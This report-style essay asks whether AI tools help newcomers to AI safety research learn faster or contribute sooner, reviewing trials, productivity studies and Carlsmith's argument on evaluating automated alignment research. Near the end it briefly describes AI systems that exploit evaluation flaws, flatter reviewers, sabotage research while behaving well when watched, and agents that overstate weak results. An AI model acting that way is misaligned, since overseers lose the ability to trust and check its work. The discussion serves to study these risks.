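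He also thinks the safety community should prepare for every plausible period, while individuals specialise in the one where they can do the most. People who might finish training too late tend to imagine how foolish they would feel, and he warns them not to treat that regret as proof of a bad decision. A newcomer who can't be ready by 2027 doesn't need to prepare for that possibility if enough experienced researchers are already working on it.

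## Do people learn research skills faster with AI help?

AI help can speed up learning, but usually only modestly, and only if the learner still does much of the thinking. In randomised trials, people who asked a chatbot for explanations often knew slightly more afterwards than people who had no AI, while those who asked it for answers often knew less. Most of these trials cover school subjects, factual knowledge or programming. Claims about how AI help affects research taste are based on argument and on comparisons with professions such as law and surgery.

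### Learning and performance

*Performance* is what someone produces with a tool, and *learning* is what they can do or judge afterwards without it. A fellow whose AI agent builds an experiment in a day instead of a week has performed better, but they have learned something only if they could now build a similar experiment themselves or see what is wrong with one.

AI help can greatly improve people's performance on a task without helping them learn more. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews a trial in which 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Children who could use OpenAI's code generator, Codex, did 1.67 standard deviations better on the exercises than those who could not. On a test without Codex straight afterwards, the two groups did about the same. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores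 vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD lifts an average learner above 58% of the comparison group, and a gain of 1.67 SD lifts them above 95%.

Figures on how much work people do with AI are weak evidence of what they are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can detect new skills but cover few people.

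Learners often misjudge how much AI helps them learn. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the real effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, so some experience of learning with it may correct the overestimate.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

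The participants in that trial were 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool as well as ordinary sources, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. On a test that everyone took without aids immediately afterwards, the students who had access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead.

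Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, but about six had it do the work. These students' essays were 1.50 SD better than those of the group without AI. When everyone wrote a second essay without help a week later, theirs were 0.14 SD worse than that group's.

Two problems make the overall gain less certain. Some students with AI broke the rules during the first test, which may explain about a fifth of their immediate advantage. Also, if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one measured a week later about 7% of the time.

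The trial also gave both groups the same amount of time. Students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading, but outside a laboratory they might have finished early and done something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests that many do. It uses data from a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. This was not an experiment, so other changes over those years could have contributed to the declines, but the data come from students working as they normally would.

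*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in a Turkish high school. Some pupils used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a comparison group had textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils took part, over four 90-minute maths sessions. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the comparison group but scored 17% worse on a later test without the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes convert that loss to 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil down to the 42nd percentile.

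Pupils with a tutor that gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems than the comparison group but scored about the same on the test. Withholding answers prevented the harm but did not increase learning.

Adults can lose out in the same way after only a few minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online solved fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the more careful of the two fraction experiments, which analyzed 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the comparison group (a difference of 0.20 SD).

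The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Participants also weren't paid more for correct answers, so they had less reason to keep going once the assistant was gone than someone trying to start a research career would.

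Kestin, a Harvard physicist, had more success with a tutor called PS2 Pal. According to KQED, it prompted students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. His paper, "AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning", compared the tutor with classes in which students solve problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. This is a harder test than a comparison with a textbook, because such classes are already good teaching.

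Kestin had also given the tutor the feedback he planned to use in class for every problem. Nobody can prepare such feedback for a research question whose answer is unknown. An AI tutor could still teach a newcomer how activation patching works, but it might be wrong about why a patching experiment gave a strange result, and the newcomer might not notice.

Across 14 trials with students, Contractor and Reyes find an average gain of 0.19 SD on tests taken without AI (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). They also found six experiments that steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, for instance by giving them written guidance or making them take notes. This improved later scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest effect came from a trial with 95 undergraduates revising construction engineering. Compared with a group that had only lecture slides, students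 who followed structured prompts scored 0.86 SD higher, and those who used the AI as they liked scored 0.09 SD higher.

Whether the learner attempts the problem therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between gains and losses. In one of the two exceptions, students given written guidance pasted fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise.

### Learning to program

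The trials match research training most closely in programming, where the results are worse than the overall average. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

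Developers who had used the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale than those who had worked without AI, a difference of 0.74 SD. The average AI user would be at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The AI users were also not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask.

The group without AI did better on average at every level of coding experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. A software engineer moving into AI safety could also learn an interpretability library less well with AI help.

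Anthropic reports that the largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to developers without AI running into more errors and having to resolve them alone. Debugging is also the skill a supervised contributor needs to tell whether an agent's experiment did what it was supposed to do.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways people used the assistant. The twelve people who asked for explanations or worked on concepts averaged about 69% on the quiz, at least as high as the group without AI. Another twelve, who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, averaged about 33%. People who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions to understand the result had the highest average, 86%, so generating code first doesn't necessarily prevent learning. But only two to seven people used the assistant in each way, and better programmers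 may have chosen better habits.

The table shows this result alongside those of the other programming trials in Contractor and Reyes's review. A positive number means that people who had AI help did better on a test they took without it.

| Learners | Practice | AI tool | Effect on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 children new to programming | Ten sessions of Python | Code generator | −0.05 SD at once, +0.41 SD a week later |
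| 275 university students in Munich | One 90-minute Java exercise | Tutor with limited help | −0.07 SD |
| The same 275 students | The same exercise | Unrestricted ChatGPT | −0.01 SD |
| 107 university students in Germany | Python practice | ChatGPT | +0.25 SD |
| 69 university students in Germany | Python practice | ChatGPT | +0.42 SD |
| 52 developers | Two tasks with a new library | GPT-4o assistant | −0.74 SD |

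Only the developers' loss is clearly too large to be due to chance. It may be partly because Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could. A fellow with a mentor meeting the next morning is under similar pressure, but someone who sets aside a month to learn the basics has time to ask why the code works.

The developers' assistant also answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write whole programs, because the user no longer has to think about what to ask. They didn't test this, and current agents can explain code better than GPT-4o could.

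A larger trial with working adults is less informative than its size suggests. The consulting firm BCG (2024) had 480 of its consultants each do two of three short data-science tasks. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 did the tasks better than those with ordinary online resources, but knew no more when they later answered questions without GPT-4. Fortune (2024) concluded that AI had not "reskilled" them. But BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* reports that consultants who had done the coding task scored no better on a coding question than those who hadn't. If the task taught people so little, the trial had little chance of detecting whether AI helped or hindered learning.

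All these trials are also short compared with the months a newcomer spends on the basics. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the results from Liu and colleagues and from Shen and Tamkin do not establish a lasting loss of skill. A developer who did badly on the Trio quiz might catch up after a week of using the library at work.

### Learning to judge research

Learning research judgement is more like learning law than learning fractions or Python. Cline (2026) describes how junior lawyers learn to spot issues and judge strategy over years of supervised work. A junior drafts a memo, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it. Fellows and mentors work in much the same way.

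Results from law are mixed. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better at a later stage without it. The economist Autor registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, of a specialised tool that drafts and critiques patent claims. Contractor and Reyes report that using the tool improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not juniors'.

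Perhaps the seniors could learn from the tool because they could tell which of its suggestions were good. If research works the same way, people who are already close to leading it would learn the most from AI, and newcomers, who have the most to learn, would learn the least. The patent trial alone can't establish this, because the juniors may have just needed more practice with the tool.

Results from surgical training are more hopeful, at least where software can measure each attempt. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies with 268 participants who practised surgical skills in simulation. Experts rated participants taught by AI tutors slightly higher, by 0.20 points, than those taught by human experts, although the review rates the certainty of this result as low. In one of the earlier trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs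 Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 students with the AI tutor said they would prefer to learn from both the AI and a human expert.

Software can detect some research mistakes, such as leaking test data into training or making a comparison with too few samples. An AI tutor that caught these mistakes on every attempt could teach a newcomer faster than a mentor who looks at the work once a week. It would help less with choosing a research question, because no software scores that choice.

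Research taste also includes judging whether to believe a result. *Verification Learning Theory* gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, supported only by a trial with trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement. A safety researcher faces the same problem when someone tests a method on small models and claims that it will work on large ones.

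The paper cites a month-long study in which people judged claims better while talking to an AI, but became less accurate over time at judging new claims without it. The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims could explain the decline. It is therefore only a weak reason for concern about researchers who ask an AI whether each paper is convincing before deciding for themselves.

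### Would faster experiments build research taste?

The best argument that AI could shorten the training of research leads is that they would find out sooner whether their ideas work. At six months per idea, someone working alone sees ten results in five years. Suppose half of that time goes on coding and debugging, and the other half on running experiments and interpreting the results. An agent that did the coding and debugging instantly would cut each test to three months, so the learner would see ten results in two and a half years. If research taste depended only on the number of finished tests, the learner would develop the same taste in half the time.

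A trainee with a good mentor would gain less from two more finished tests a year, because they already hear an expert opinion on an idea every week. The gain would also be smaller in areas where the experiment itself takes months.

The argument assumes that the learner still makes the choices. Someone who picks a question, writes down a prediction and then has an agent run the experiment can compare the outcome with their prediction. If the agent picks the question, chooses the data and writes the conclusion, the learner finds out how the agent's idea turned out and is in much the same position as the pupils who copied answers from the chatbot. This is an inference from trials in other subjects, and none of the trials described here measured whether faster experiments improve people's choice of research questions.

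Newcomers can also learn the wrong lesson from quick results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for instance, treated weak negative results from small datasets as important findings. An experienced researcher would see that such results are inconclusive, but a newcomer might decide that the idea was bad and avoid similar ideas for years.

Trainees may learn only part of the skill even from reliable results. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 training methods per problem within two days. A trainee who predicted every score before seeing it would get far more practice at guessing which methods raise a score than a lone researcher gets in a career. But to learn whether the score measures honesty, they would have to find cases where a model scores well and still deceives people, and that could take as long as it does now.

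### How much could a three-year lag shrink?

Suppose a recruit needs a year to learn the basics (programming, machine learning and how to run experiments), then two years to learn to judge research. If AI halves the time for the basics but doesn't help with judgement, total training time falls from 36 months to 30. Someone who already programs well and needs only two months for the basics would save one month.

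It is optimistic to assume that AI halves the time needed to learn the basics. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students without AI improved by 1.02 SD during the session, and access to AI added 0.28 SD, or about 27%. If learning rises in proportion to study time, students with AI would have needed about 27 minutes to learn what the others learned in 35, a saving of roughly a fifth. The saving would be larger if people learn less in the last few minutes than in the first, and smaller if some of the gain fades. The programming trials do not reliably show any saving.

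The table uses the simple model of a recruit's value, in which the recruit produces nothing during training. The last two columns give the share of expected value that remains after the delay, each for a different median time to substantial automation.

| Effect of AI on training | Training lag | Median of 4 years | Median of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 59% | 35% |
| Halves 2 months of basics | 35 months | 60% | 36% |
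| Cuts 12 months of basics by a fifth | 33.6 months | 62% | 38% |
| Halves 12 months of basics | 30 months | 65% | 42% |
| Halves 12 months of basics and 24 months of judgement | 18 months | 77% | 59% |

Cutting the two years spent learning to judge research by a quarter would save six months, as much as halving the time spent on the basics. For a future research lead, AI's effect on judgement therefore matters more than its effect on the skills that most of the trials measured.

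## Can AI assistants make newcomers useful before they are fully trained?

AI tools can help newcomers do useful work sooner by supplying skills they lack, even if they don't learn any faster. Someone who has never written code to train a model can have an agent write it and begin a real experiment in the first week. This works best on tasks that are similar to many done before and where mistakes are noticed quickly. But senior researchers can use the same tools to do those tasks without a newcomer.

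Starting useful work earlier could matter more than learning faster. Suppose AI help lets a recruit with a three-year training lag do half as much as a trained researcher from the end of the sixth month until training ends. In the simple model of a recruit's value, the share of that value they keep rises from 59% to 76% if the median time until AI automates the research is four years, and from 35% to 60% if it is two. Halving a year spent on the basics raised the shares only to 65% and 42%. The calculation assumes that work done with AI help is worth as much as the same work was before everybody had the tools.

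### Where beginners gained most

The clearest case of a tool substituting for experience comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and staff could ignore it. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those handled by the best staff. Trainers could run only a few sessions a week, so staff got access at different times, and the researchers could compare those who had the tool with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

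Staff with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. The less skilled solved 30% more, while the most experienced and skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. People with two months' experience and the tool did as well as people with more than six months' experience and no tool, so the tool made up for at least four months of experience. Some of the gain came from learning, since staff were still more productive during outages than they had been before they had the tool.

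The customer-support assistant helped beginners because it had millions of words of good practice to copy, and the less skilled staff began to write more like the best ones. AI safety has plenty of published code, but hardly any record of why experienced researchers dropped one idea and kept another. Even in customer support, the benefit can be shallower than it looks. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI improved how staff dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems.

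Programming is closer to a newcomer's work in AI safety. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review), though the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 6% to 46%.

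Only the Microsoft trial recorded seniority. According to DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity*, output rose by 27–39% among developers who had joined more recently and by 8–13% among those with longer tenure, depending on the measure. Junior developers gained 21–40% and senior ones 7–16%. Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Even the juniors were professional programmers at Microsoft, so they knew much more than an undergraduate who is new to machine learning.

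Other studies of programmers suggest the opposite. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using data up to the end of 2024. Less experienced developers used AI the most, but the experienced ones got the productivity gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Google's summer 2024 AI tools with 96 of the company's engineers. AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, though with wide uncertainty, and engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with it.

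### Where the gains shrank or disappeared

Experienced developers can lose time to an AI assistant in code they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. It randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

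That result applies to the models of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) tested later tools with 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits, although neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. For example, one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

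The first trial may also have missed some of the benefit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he kept large, open-ended projects that started from scratch out of the trial, and he thought AI might have helped more with those. A newcomer's first project also usually starts from scratch.

Junior engineers gained no more from AI than senior engineers did at a software company that had asked its engineers to double their output with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, as they adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and then Claude Code. By the end, the newest models they used were from the Claude Opus 4.6 generation. Pull requests per active developer doubled. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a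 rise of about 46% to AI, but developers chose when to start using it, so the true effect could be higher or lower.

Starting to use AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among those one grade higher, though the differences between grades could be due to chance. The gain built up slowly, and developers doubled their output only after using AI for about nine months. A newcomer who has three months for a first project may spend much of that time learning how to work with the agent.

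A newcomer's extra code also has to become finished research. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers using AI tools from 2022 to 2026 with similar developers a year earlier. Developers with autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

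Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If code (C) and human effort (H) count equally, finished output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

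If code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Researchers report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People can use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive display of their data that the project doesn't need. Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the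 lowest figures.

AI did not clearly help beginners in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks. A random half could use the leading AI models of summer 2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

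So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often got the details wrong when a task needed analysis. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

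### Familiar problems and visible mistakes

AI seems to help a beginner most when it was trained on many similar problems and the beginner soon notices its mistakes. This explains the differences between the studies better than the age of the model does. GPT-3, the oldest model, moved new support staff ahead by four months of experience, while models released about five years later made no clear difference to whether laboratory beginners finished their tasks. The table applies this explanation to five of the studies. Its two middle columns are rough judgements, not measurements.

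| Study and tools | Had the AI seen similar problems? | When do mistakes show? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: GPT-3, 2020–21 | Yes, in thousands of past chats | Usually during the chat | Mainly beginners |
| Cui and colleagues: Copilot, 2022–23 | Mostly | Often at once, when the code won't run | Everyone, juniors probably most |
| Becker and colleagues: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Not the unwritten rules of each project | Often only when someone reviews the code | Nobody on average |
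| Hong and colleagues: leading models of mid-2025 | General procedures, but not every detail | Sometimes days later | Little clear difference |
| He and colleagues: Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | More so in newer code | In tests and reviews | Engineers at all levels, and managers most |

AI assistants help most with problems that are familiar to the AI but not to the person using it. Support staff gained most on moderately rare problems, which they had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the AI to learn from. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so their age may not explain the difference.

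A tool that is often wrong wastes little time if its mistakes are easy to see. At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran their code through the compiler, which turns it into a runnable program, almost twice as often, and the share of those runs that succeeded fell by about 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions to see whether they worked, which takes only a few seconds when the compiler rejects the bad ones. But a laboratory beginner who trusts a wrong detail can lose several days.

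No study varied familiarity and visibility separately, so the results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues counted finished procedures, but Cui and colleagues didn't count finished products. If they had, the juniors' advantage might have been smaller, because Demirer and colleagues found that AI had much less effect on finished software than on code.

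### A newcomer's first project

Suppose a fellow's first project is to test whether a model that refuses dangerous requests still refuses them after further training on harmless text.

The fellow begins by **reproducing an earlier result**. This step is well suited to AI help because agents can already rerun many published studies from their code and data, and the fellow knows what number to expect. If refusals fell from 95% to 70% in the paper and the agent gets 94% instead of 70%, the fellow can tell that something is wrong. An agent could cut this step from weeks to days, although few people need a known result reproduced.

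**Building the new test** is riskier because an agent can write the code, but there is no published result to check it against. The code might count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". If the extra training damages the model so badly that it produces nonsense, the code will find no refusals and record that the model has become dangerous. The code will run without errors, and the result will look exciting. A fellow who reads fifty of the model's replies will spot the problem immediately, even with little programming experience.

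Other flaws aren't visible in the replies. An agent might test only 20 requests and report that refusals fell from 18 to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same rate of decline across 200 requests, from 180 to 150, would almost certainly not be due to chance. A fellow who doesn't know enough statistics to ask for the larger test may base the rest of the project on a chance result.

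An agent can then **run the experiments** overnight, restart the ones that crash and collect the results. This frees the fellow's time, but the project won't finish much sooner if training each model takes days on the available chips.

**Working out what the results mean** needs the most experience. Refusals might have fallen because of something in the harmless text, or because any further training weakens them. To find out which, the fellow has to train another copy on different text and compare the two. An AI assistant can list ten such explanations and a test for each, but the fellow probably can't tell which two matter, so an hour with a mentor helps most here.

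AI can turn notes and graphs into a readable draft within an hour. It can also turn a weak result into a confident claim, as the agents did when they tried to write papers for NeurIPS. Mentors used to be able to see from a clumsy draft which parts the fellow hadn't understood, but now they have to ask.

The times below are invented, but they show how the savings might add up over a 12-week project.

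| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an earlier result | 2 | 0.5 |
| Build the new test | 3 | 1 |
| Run the experiments | 2 | 2 |
| Check for mistakes | 1 | 2 |
| Interpret the results and follow them up | 3 | 3 |
| Write up | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The first two steps, which are mostly coding, go more than three times as fast, but the whole project goes only 1.3 times as fast. Checking takes longer because the fellow didn't write the code. If AI help also lets the fellow start the project after one month of study instead of two, they will finish it about three months after starting to study, instead of nearly five.

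### Who gains from the tool?

If a fellow can run this project with an agent, the mentor can use the same agent to run it without the fellow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out that a company whose beginners become more productive may hire more of them, or may try to build AI that replaces them. They couldn't tell from their data which would happen.

A made-up example shows why a faster newcomer may add little. Without AI, a senior researcher needs 30 hours to run an experiment. A newcomer needs six weeks, plus an hour of mentoring a week from the senior researcher. The senior researcher could have done a fifth of an experiment in those six hours, so the newcomer adds a net 0.8 of an experiment in six weeks, or about 0.13 a week.

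With an agent, the newcomer finishes the experiment in two weeks and needs two hours of mentoring. The senior can now direct an agent through the same experiment in three hours, so they could have done two-thirds of it in the time they spend mentoring. The newcomer's net contribution is therefore a third of an experiment in two weeks, or 0.17 a week. This is only a quarter more than without an agent, even though the newcomer works three times as fast. If agents improve until the senior needs less than two hours for the experiment, and mentoring still takes two, the newcomer's net contribution becomes negative.

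The senior researcher could also run 13 experiments in a 40-hour week at three hours each. Few people have 13 questions worth testing every week, so one more experiment is worth less than it used to be. A newcomer may contribute more by finding that one of the 13 results is wrong than by running another experiment.

People who can check results seem to be in short supply once AI writes the code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and AI took over much of the reviewing. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but some mistakes take longer to surface than the study lasted.

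Newcomers' work may need more checking than it gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that reviewers on open-source projects approved AI-assisted contributions faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members. A safety team that did the same could publish a newcomer's mistake. It is also unclear whether newcomers could check an agent's code well for others, since debugging was the skill that suffered most when developers learned a new library with AI help.

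The evidence on who gains is mixed. Chat suggestions and autocomplete helped beginners most. Demirer and colleagues still found larger effects among less active developers when the tools were agents, but a less active developer can be very experienced. At the company He and colleagues studied, the largest gain, 86%, went to managers, and they suggest that AI let people who had previously written little code contribute more. The machine-learning professor who now tests his ideas with Claude Code instead of asking a student is in a similar position. Senior engineers interviewed by MATS also got more out of these tools than juniors did.

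A newcomer gains in the same way if they already know something the research team doesn't. A security specialist may know how an attacker would try to get around a safeguard, and a psychologist may know how to design a test that people can't easily fake. Without AI, either might need a year of programming before they could try their ideas on a model. With an agent, they could start within weeks, and the senior researcher could not easily replace them with the same agent. A recent graduate whose main strength is writing code for other people's experiments has less to add, however early they start.

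## What is a trained researcher worth once AI does most of the experiments?

People who finish training after AI has taken over most experiments can still be valuable, but only if they have learned to choose questions and judge results well. Knowing how to run experiments won't be enough.

### How free experiments change the value of judgement

Two kinds of work are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. An agent that writes code is a substitute for a person who writes code and a complement to a person who decides what the code should test.

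Suppose a project worth 100 points needs 30 hours of execution work and 10 hours of judgement, meaning choosing the question and interpreting the results. A researcher working alone finishes one project in a 40-hour week, so each hour of their time is worth 2.5 points. If an agent takes over the execution work at almost no cost, the researcher can spend all 40 hours on judgement and finish four projects, so each hour is worth 10 points. Someone who can do only execution work then adds almost nothing.

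The gain is smaller if good questions are scarce. If the four projects are worth 100, 60, 30 and 10 points, an hour of judgement is worth 5 points instead of 10. The gain also ends once AI can supply the judgement, because an hour of a person's judgement is then worth no more than the same judgement costs from an AI. In Anthropic's April study, an hour of an agent's work cost $22.

The quality of AI's work also affects how much a researcher's judgement is worth. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the different tasks multiply, so one task done badly lowers the value of the others. If execution has a quality of 0.5 and judgement 0.4, the project scores 0.2, and doubling the quality of judgement adds another 0.2. If AI raises execution to 1, the same improvement in judgement adds 0.4. Automation also gives people more time for the tasks that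 remain. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an economics essay, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is only partial.

A shortage of people could also hold up the whole field of AI research if agents can do only some parts of it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

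But these gains go to people who can do the remaining tasks. According to MIT Sloan's summary of work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, automation sometimes makes expertise more valuable by leaving people with the hardest tasks, but it can also make a job easier to enter. In alignment research, AI is taking over the execution work that newcomers learn first, so it will probably raise the value of expertise more than it helps beginners.

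### Why evaluation is the hard part

Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people may struggle to automate alignment research because they can't tell whether the results are good. If they can recognise good work, they can train an AI to produce it, or keep adjusting the AI until it does. Otherwise, the AI may exploit flaws in the evaluation, tell people what they want to hear, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

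He distinguishes checking an output from trusting the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can work through the derivations or find out who wrote it and how. Most people do some of both. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer, but this is harder to know about an AI. To find out, researchers can study how the AI behaves on work that people can check and use that to predict how it will behave on work that they can't. They can also look inside the model.

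How well people can check an output depends on the kind of research:

- **Improving a number.** Anyone can see whether a model gives in less often to users who are wrong, although the number may not measure what matters.
- **Ordinary empirical science.** People have to interpret the results, but they can repeat an experiment or test a prediction. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this, and that science has a good record of evaluating such work. Mathematical proofs are also fairly easy to check.
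- **Conceptual research.** An example is working out whether a plan for controlling a future AI would succeed, before anyone can test it. People can only think and argue about it, and they have a poor record of settling such questions.

Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research. He suggests automating the empirical work first, then using it to test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. But he also found the AI models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, so newcomers shouldn't assume conceptual work is safe from automation.

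A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb various neurotransmitters and found that studies reported very different numbers. Somebody has to work out what each study measured before anyone can use the numbers. If alignment experiments are similar, human judgement will remain valuable in empirical research for longer than Carlsmith's division between empirical and conceptual work suggests.

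Carlsmith leaves room for people to contribute after AI matches the best human researchers. He uses "hand-off" for the point when people no longer play a meaningful role in making sure automated alignment research is safe and good. Before then, people might let the AI work without interruption and step in only when they find a problem. A recruit who finishes training after much of the research is automated but before hand-off could still help with this oversight.

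Checking becomes more important if the AI might deliberately sabotage the research. Such an AI could behave well whenever people study it, so people would have to rely more on examining its work. Carlsmith would prefer not to use such an AI at all, but thinks people could get empirical research from it more safely than conceptual research.

### Checks for one, three and six years of training

According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, people would at first set the research targets, judge whether results apply outside the experiment, and combine the evidence into an overall assessment of whether the next AI is safe. Later, AI would do more of this too, and people would act more like a funding body, evaluating finished research and deciding where resources go. A recruit who finishes training late might find that only this later role is left, which suits a research lead better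 than a beginner.

AI-written research may also contain mistakes that people aren't used to checking for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would let the model being tested infer what the researchers are looking for. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers could make this problem worse, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

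The table gives rough estimates of who could do which checks, assuming full-time training with a good mentor. The estimates are based on the order in which researchers usually learn these skills, and nobody has tested them directly.

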